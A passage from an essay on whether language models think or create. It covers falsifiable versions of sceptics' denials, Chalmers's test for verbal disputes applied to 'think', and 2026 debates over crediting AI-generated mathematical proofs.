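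How a model was built matters for the same reason. Gilestro imagines that one of today's models arrived on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He expects many people would find it easier to believe it was intelligent. This may partly be prejudice, but they also wouldn't know that the model had learned from human writing, and knowing that makes some of its clever remarks less impressive.

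Someone who drops a criterion should explain what it failed to measure, preferably before the results are in. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) set out in advance which Olympiad results would be informative and which would only generate excitement. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals showed little progress. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. This explanation is more useful than the objection that contests aren't real mathematics, because it implies that a slightly different set of problems would have been more informative.

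A critic with a good objection can also name the next result to look for. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved a new lower bound on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson called it the result that excited him most. Two commenters replied that the model had only applied known techniques, which one of them thought any specialist would have tried first. Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound had been stuck at about n² for decades. One of the commenters also doubted that the proof was a step towards Valiant's much stronger conjecture about the permanent. In November, models proved that conjecture. The commenter may still have been right about the August method, but nobody can now use the objection to argue that models will never get further.

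### Arguments that no experiment can settle

Searle's argument that a program can't produce understanding makes no prediction about what programs will do. He allows that the man in the Chinese Room could answer as well as a native speaker. Gilestro's rule is that a view is in the trap if it fails any one of the first three tests, and Searle's view seems to qualify because no behaviour could change his verdict.

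This shows that the rule is too strict. No observation could refute the claim that there is no largest prime number either, but we don't count that against the claim, because we judge it by its proof. Popper himself thought we could discuss unfalsifiable philosophical theories rationally by asking whether they solve the problems they are meant to solve. Likewise, we can answer Searle by questioning his premises, such as the assumption that meaning can't arise from the organisation of a whole system. Hussain and colleagues exclude Searle's argument from their complaint about people who dismiss language models as "just" something simpler, because he says what is missing and why it matters.

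Gilestro also lists several grounds on which a careful sceptic could accept all the experiments and still deny that models are intelligent in the sense that matters. For example, a model's words may not connect to perception and action, or the model may follow the norms of language without recognising them as norms. He thinks researchers could investigate both possibilities by studying models trained on images as well as text and by seeing how models correct themselves. He asks such sceptics to explain why the missing property belongs to intelligence and not to something else, such as consciousness or moral status.

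Someone who argues on purely conceptual grounds that language models can't understand can't also use their mistakes as evidence. If no success could show that a model understands, then miscounting the r's in "strawberry" doesn't show that it fails to understand. People often combine the two arguments, citing mistakes when models make them and returning to the conceptual argument when models succeed.

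### What would show that models don't think?

People who believe that models think can protect their view in the same way. If a model fails a puzzle, they can blame the tokens, the output limit, the wording of the question or a company's settings. Each excuse is sometimes correct. But if they accept every success as evidence of thought and explain away every failure, their claim is no more falsifiable than Jefferson's.

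The claim that some language model thinks is also logically harder to refute than the claim that none does. One black swan refutes the claim that no swans are black, but to refute the claim that some swan is black, you would have to check every swan. Anyone who defends the claim that some language model thinks should therefore name a model and an ability.

For example, someone might claim that a model solves knights-and-knaves puzzles by reasoning. They could agree beforehand to give up the claim if the model's accuracy fell sharply when researchers changed the islanders' names, or if altering its internal state for "Ben is a knave" made no difference to its conclusions about anyone else. The Dallas experiment was a similar test. If Claude had still answered "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California, that would have been evidence that the Texas features weren't doing what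 they seemed to do.

Gilestro thinks the evidence has shifted the burden of proof to people who deny that models are intelligent. He suggests asking which failures would justify lowering our opinion of a model. That is a good question, but people need to answer it before they see the failures. His definition of intelligence, which requires success across a wide range of environments, could also let people excuse a result they dislike. He counts mathematics, conversation and fiction as different environments, but admits that a sceptic could count them all as a single environment, text.

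### Five denials

Vague denials that language models can think or create are usually poorly worded versions of claims that people could check. The table lists five common denials and gives a testable version of each except the fifth, which has none.

| Vague denial | A testable version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "It only repeats what it has read." | No model will settle a famous open problem before someone publishes a solution. | Refuted in May 2026, when a model disproved the unit distance conjecture |
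| "It never works anything out." | If a question requires an intermediate step, changing the model's internal state for that step won't change its answer to match. | Refuted for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced Texas with California |
| "It has no common sense." | On new puzzles that nobody has put online, models will overlook an important change more often than people with the same instructions. | Open. All 20 of Collins and Thorne's models overlooked the value of a goat, but the people had extra instructions |
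| "It isn't really creative." | Mathematicians who don't know who posed a question will choose to work on models' questions less often than on those of their colleagues. | Open |
| "It has no real understanding, whatever it does." | None, because "whatever it does" rules out any test of its behaviour, and "real" gives no clue about what to look for inside it. | Without a test |

Someone who makes one of these denials may object that the testable version of it isn't what they meant. That is fair if they offer another version before the next result comes out. For instance, someone who says models only repeat what they have read might mean that models never use a method no human has used. Experts could check this for the Unique Games proof by tracing where each part of its code came from.

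The fourth version is the fairest way to test the complaint of Häggström's colleague. Researchers could collect a hundred new questions from models and a hundred from professional mathematicians, remove the names, publish them together and count how many from each group led to papers over the next five years. Models would only need to do as well as the mathematicians, whose creativity nobody doubts, even if none of their questions was as important as the Riemann hypothesis.

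## Is the disagreement only about words?

Two people can agree about how a model did in every test and still disagree about whether it thinks, perhaps only because they use the word "think" differently. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, and the best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

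### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers describes a test that works even when nobody can define the disputed word:

1. Ban the word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim that the two people can state without it, that they really disagree about, and that is part of their original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute wasn't only about the word. If they can't, it probably was.

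Roughly, a claim is part of the dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, so without the word "planet" they have very little left to disagree about.

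Chalmers stresses that the test's result depends on who is arguing. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. So we can't say whether the argument about language models is only about words for everyone who has it, but we can try the test on a particular pair.

### Doing without "think"

Suppose Nora says that a language model thinks, and Omar says it doesn't. Both have watched it solve the knights-and-knaves puzzle that has a dozen islanders. They agree to stop using "think", "reason", "understand" and "mind".

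Nora says the model can solve puzzles of this kind that nobody has written before. Omar replies that it will fail if the islanders answer by ringing bells, because few puzzles in its training text look like that. They disagree about how the model will do on a new task, and they can find out who is right in an afternoon by writing twenty such puzzles and giving them to the model.

Nora then says changing the model's internal state for "Ben is a knave" would change its conclusions about the other islanders. Omar expects no such effect because he suspects the model is adapting a memorised solution. This disagreement is about the mechanism, and an experiment like the one with Texas and California could settle it.

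Suppose both tests support Nora's view and Omar accepts the results, but he says, "It doesn't feel like anything to be that model." If Nora answers that she never said it did, the rest of their dispute was verbal, because Omar was using "think" for something that requires experience and Nora wasn't. If she answers that solving the puzzle probably does feel like something to the model, they have a real disagreement, which they have stated without the word "think".

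Omar might also say that the model still isn't *really* doing it. He then has to explain what "it" is without using the banned words. If he can, they have a new claim to discuss; otherwise, they disagree only about what to call the thing the model does.

The same test can expose a false agreement. An engineer and a lonely user may both say that a chatbot thinks, but the engineer means that it solves problems and the user means that it cares about him. If they had to describe the chatbot without the word "thinks", they would find that they disagree about almost everything that matters to the user.

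### Disagreements about experience

Nora and Omar can't break down their disagreement about experience as they did the others. If they ban "conscious", they can still ask whether the model has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be the model, but these are the same question in other words. If they ban those phrases too, they may be unable to say what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks this is because the concept is too basic for anyone to state the dispute in simpler terms, not because the dispute is verbal. He calls this a bedrock dispute, and gives disputes about what people morally ought to do as another example.

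Chalmers warns that people can rarely justify refusing to explain a word any further, as a sceptic might with "thinks". If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and disagree only about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". Someone who uses "thinking" to mean conscious thought can reasonably claim to have reached bedrock, because of the word "conscious". Someone who means solving problems or drawing inferences can't, since Nora and Omar described both without the word "thinking".

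Dennett rejects even the exception for consciousness. In his view, once we know what a system can tell apart, what it can report and what else it can do, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. If he is right, Nora and Omar's last disagreement is verbal too. Philosophers therefore disagree about which disagreements are verbal. The one about consciousness matters for language models because people could soon know a great deal about what a model does and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

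### Can submarines swim?

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers can build both without knowing why.

The comparison holds only when the facts are known. Naval engineers know how a submarine moves, so they lose nothing by giving up the word "swim". When Nora and Omar gave up the word "think", they still had two experiments to do. Dijkstra's remark is a good reply to someone who says the model isn't really thinking but can't explain what thinking is. It is a poor reply to someone who predicts that the model will fail on a new puzzle.

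Turing also dismissed the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. His date was too early. Many people now speak of machines that way, but others still contradict them.

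The two changes Turing mentions are different. A computer used to be a person who did calculations for a living. When people began to use the word for machines, they gave it a new meaning; they hadn't discovered that the machines were clerks. If "think" changes in the same way, Turing's prediction could come true without anyone learning anything about machines. But people can also change their opinion because of evidence, as Omar did when the model solved the puzzle with the bells. If a survey found more people saying "machines think", we couldn't tell from that which of these had happened.

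Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that whether a machine can think was an unusual question, though not an idle one. In the *Blue Book*, notes dictated in 1933–34, he contrasts it with a question somebody might have asked a century earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas, which an inventor could answer by building the machine. "A machine thinks" seemed to him a kind of nonsense, as if someone had asked what colour the number 3 is. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he denies that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical statement. He says that we describe only a human being "and what is like one" as thinking, though we also say that dolls think, and perhaps ghosts.

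The later remark leaves more room for thinking machines than the earlier one, because a machine can become more like a person, whereas nothing could make the number 3 more like a coloured object. Today's chatbots resemble people in conversation, but they have no childhood and no face. Wittgenstein doesn't say which similarities matter. We can't find out by studying how people used the word "think" in 1953, because they had never met a machine that could hold a conversation.

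### Counting "creative AI"

If the dispute is about how people use words, researchers can at least measure that. Pearson and colleagues did so for "creative", because philosophers who say creativity requires conscious intention often appeal to how people ordinarily talk. They compared the use of "creative AI" with that of "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of books up to 2022 and in a collection of online news from 2010 to 2022. The use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017, and it also rose in the news.

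Pearson and colleagues admit that some of these writers may have been denying that AI is creative, or only reporting what others say. Even those who did call AI creative may not have thought about it carefully. The phrase "creative AI" can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" usually means software for designers.

A bigger problem is that people were writing more about AI in general. Suppose writers mention AI 1,000 times in one year and 10,000 times a few years later, and 2% of the mentions in each year are of "creative AI". Uses of the phrase rise from 20 to 200, but writers may be no more inclined to call AI creative. The comparison with painters and musicians doesn't correct for this. Both counts also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The counts are weak evidence that more people now regard AI as creative, and they are no evidence about whether those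 people are right.

The banned-word test is more useful here than the counts. Pearson and colleagues agree with their opponents that today's AI has no conscious intentions, and many of those opponents accept that its products look like the products of creativity. Without the word "creative", the two sides agree about much of what AI does and lacks. They could still disagree about whether a model can produce such things reliably, or about whether we should admire it for doing so. Researchers can test only the first of these questions.

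### Whales and fish

The opposite view is that a word like "think" stands for something real, and that everyone who uses it could be wrong about what it applies to. People once counted whales as fish because they have fins and live in the sea. Naturalists then learned that whales have lungs and warm blood and feed their young on milk. On this view, they discovered that whales had never been fish.

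The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended a theory of this kind in the 1970s. He argued that if an ancient Greek applied the Greek word for gold to a lump that only looked like gold, the Greek was mistaken, even if nobody alive then could have told the difference. In his view, the word stood for a certain metal, whatever its hidden nature turned out to be.

"Think" might similarly stand for whatever goes on in people when they work something out, which psychologists would have to discover. Whether language models think would then depend on whether they do the same thing, regardless of what people say about them. Counting how often people write "creative AI" wouldn't settle the question.

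Chalmers uses the whale to argue for the opposite conclusion. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but calls them fish anyway. He and the naturalist Linnaeus may disagree only about the word. Ishmael uses "fish" for animals with a certain look and way of life, while Linnaeus uses it for a biological group. Some philosophers reply that whether a whale is a fish is still a question about whales and worth getting right. Chalmers thinks it would be "fetishistic" to care which group is *really* the fish if you already know which animals belong to each.

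This argument is convincing once the facts are known, but it leaves out why the biological grouping was worth finding. We can predict a lot about whales' anatomy and ancestry by classing them with other mammals, but little more than their shape by classing them with sharks. If people and some language models share a process, knowing about it could help us predict where both succeed and where both make mistakes. The hope of finding a real kind is a good reason to look inside models, whatever we call the process.

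Researchers might also find that there is more than one kind of thinking. Jade is two minerals with different chemical compositions, and jewellers still call both jade. Human thinking may be similar. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may carry the 1, or she may add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. If people do several different things that we call thinking, it will be hard to say that a model doesn't think because it does something different from all of them.

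### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But the choice of word may still have practical consequences. Two people can agree about what an interrogator did and disagree about whether it was torture, and the answer may determine whether he goes to prison.

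Chalmers suggests that we stop asking what a belief really is, list the jobs we want the idea of belief to do, and see which states can do them. Different states may do different jobs, and then not much depends on which of them we call "belief". We can treat thinking the same way. A hospital that wants to rely on a model for unusual cases needs a definition based on success with new tasks. A psychologist who wants to use the model to study human reasoning needs one based on the mechanism. Someone who worries that deleting the model might be wrong needs to know whether it has experiences. The model could think by the hospital's definition but not by the psychologist's, and neither would be mistaken.

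People risk adopting a definition for one purpose and using it for another. If a company advertises that its model thinks, meaning that it solves new puzzles, some customers will conclude that the model is sincere when it expresses sympathy. Chalmers uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase "ethics of terminology" for the question of what we ought to use a word to mean. Perfectly careful people could use any word to mean anything, but the rest of us draw conclusions from a word's associations, so the company has a good reason to write "solves new puzzles" instead.

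Mathematicians now face a similar choice about what counts as a contribution to a paper. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes a definition for the stated purpose of judging a paper as human research. Guo would exclude everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit people for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.

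Under this rule, a mathematician who spends a month on a calculation gets no credit for it if a standard tool could have done it. A calculation that earned credit in 2020 might earn none today. The rule may be sensible for a committee that wants to know what a person can add to the tools, but it would be a bad one for a historian who wants to know who first did the calculation.

### Who should sign a proof?

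The choice of definition had practical consequences in 2026, when models began to prove major theorems and the resulting papers needed authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published on 2 June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves authorship for people. The working group writes that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that automated systems should get neither. It also worries that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration.

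OpenAI listed itself as the only author of its paper on the unit distance problem. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that when the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the whole company deserved the credit. In August, OpenAI said that claiming human authorship for a proof an AI had generated entirely would be a misrepresentation. The company does accept responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

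In August, Anthropic published a paper about the distribution of prime numbers and listed Claude as the author. Anthropic calls it "Claude's paper", and Claude later revised it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* also says Claude wrote it.

Part of this dispute disappears if, instead of asking who the author is, we ask who found the argument, who answers for mistakes and who should get the credit. OpenAI says that its model found the arguments. The declaration doesn't deny that a model can generate a proof, but it emphasises the "collective human labor" behind any result. Both agree that people, not models, must answer for mistakes. Most publishers agree too, following an ethics committee that rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility. The real disagreement is about credit, which affects who gets jobs and prizes.

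In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the declaration, says the rule about human authorship is a political statement. He says the working group didn't deduce it from a universal concept of an author. He also quotes a colleague's complaint that OpenAI is offering to take "all responsibility and no credit".

One reader of Silicon Reckoner argues that whoever gets the credit should also take the blame, and that blaming software has no effect on it. Another thinks a model could be a co-author if a human author took responsibility for the whole paper. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman expects that attempts to preserve mathematical culture unchanged will fail, and would rather find new ways to recognise what people contribute.

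The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and doesn't allow collective authorship. It would therefore reject both companies' solutions, listing "OpenAI" or "Claude" as an author. Harris points out that OpenAI will have to name people if it wants to publish its results in the association's journals.

None of these rules treats thinking as enough for authorship. A referee may think harder about a paper than some of its authors did and still not be listed as an author. The declaration's supporters and OpenAI could both consistently keep their rules whether researchers proved that Claude thinks or that it doesn't.

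| Position | What it has to claim | Does it need a claim about thinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can be authors (*Leiden Declaration*) | Credit should go to people, who can answer for the work | No. The rule would exclude even a machine that thinks, unless its defenders changed their reasons |
| The company signs (OpenAI) | A model generated the argument, and the company will answer for it | No. It needs only a claim about where the argument came from, and nobody supposes that a company thinks |
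| Claude is the author (Anthropic) | Claude produced the paper | Not if "author" means whatever produced the argument and the text. It probably does if the byline is meant to give Claude the kind of praise a person gets for having an idea |
| People get credit only for what standard tools can't do (Guo) | We can tell which parts a tool could reproduce | No. Guo treats AI as a tool, and the rule depends only on what the tool can do |
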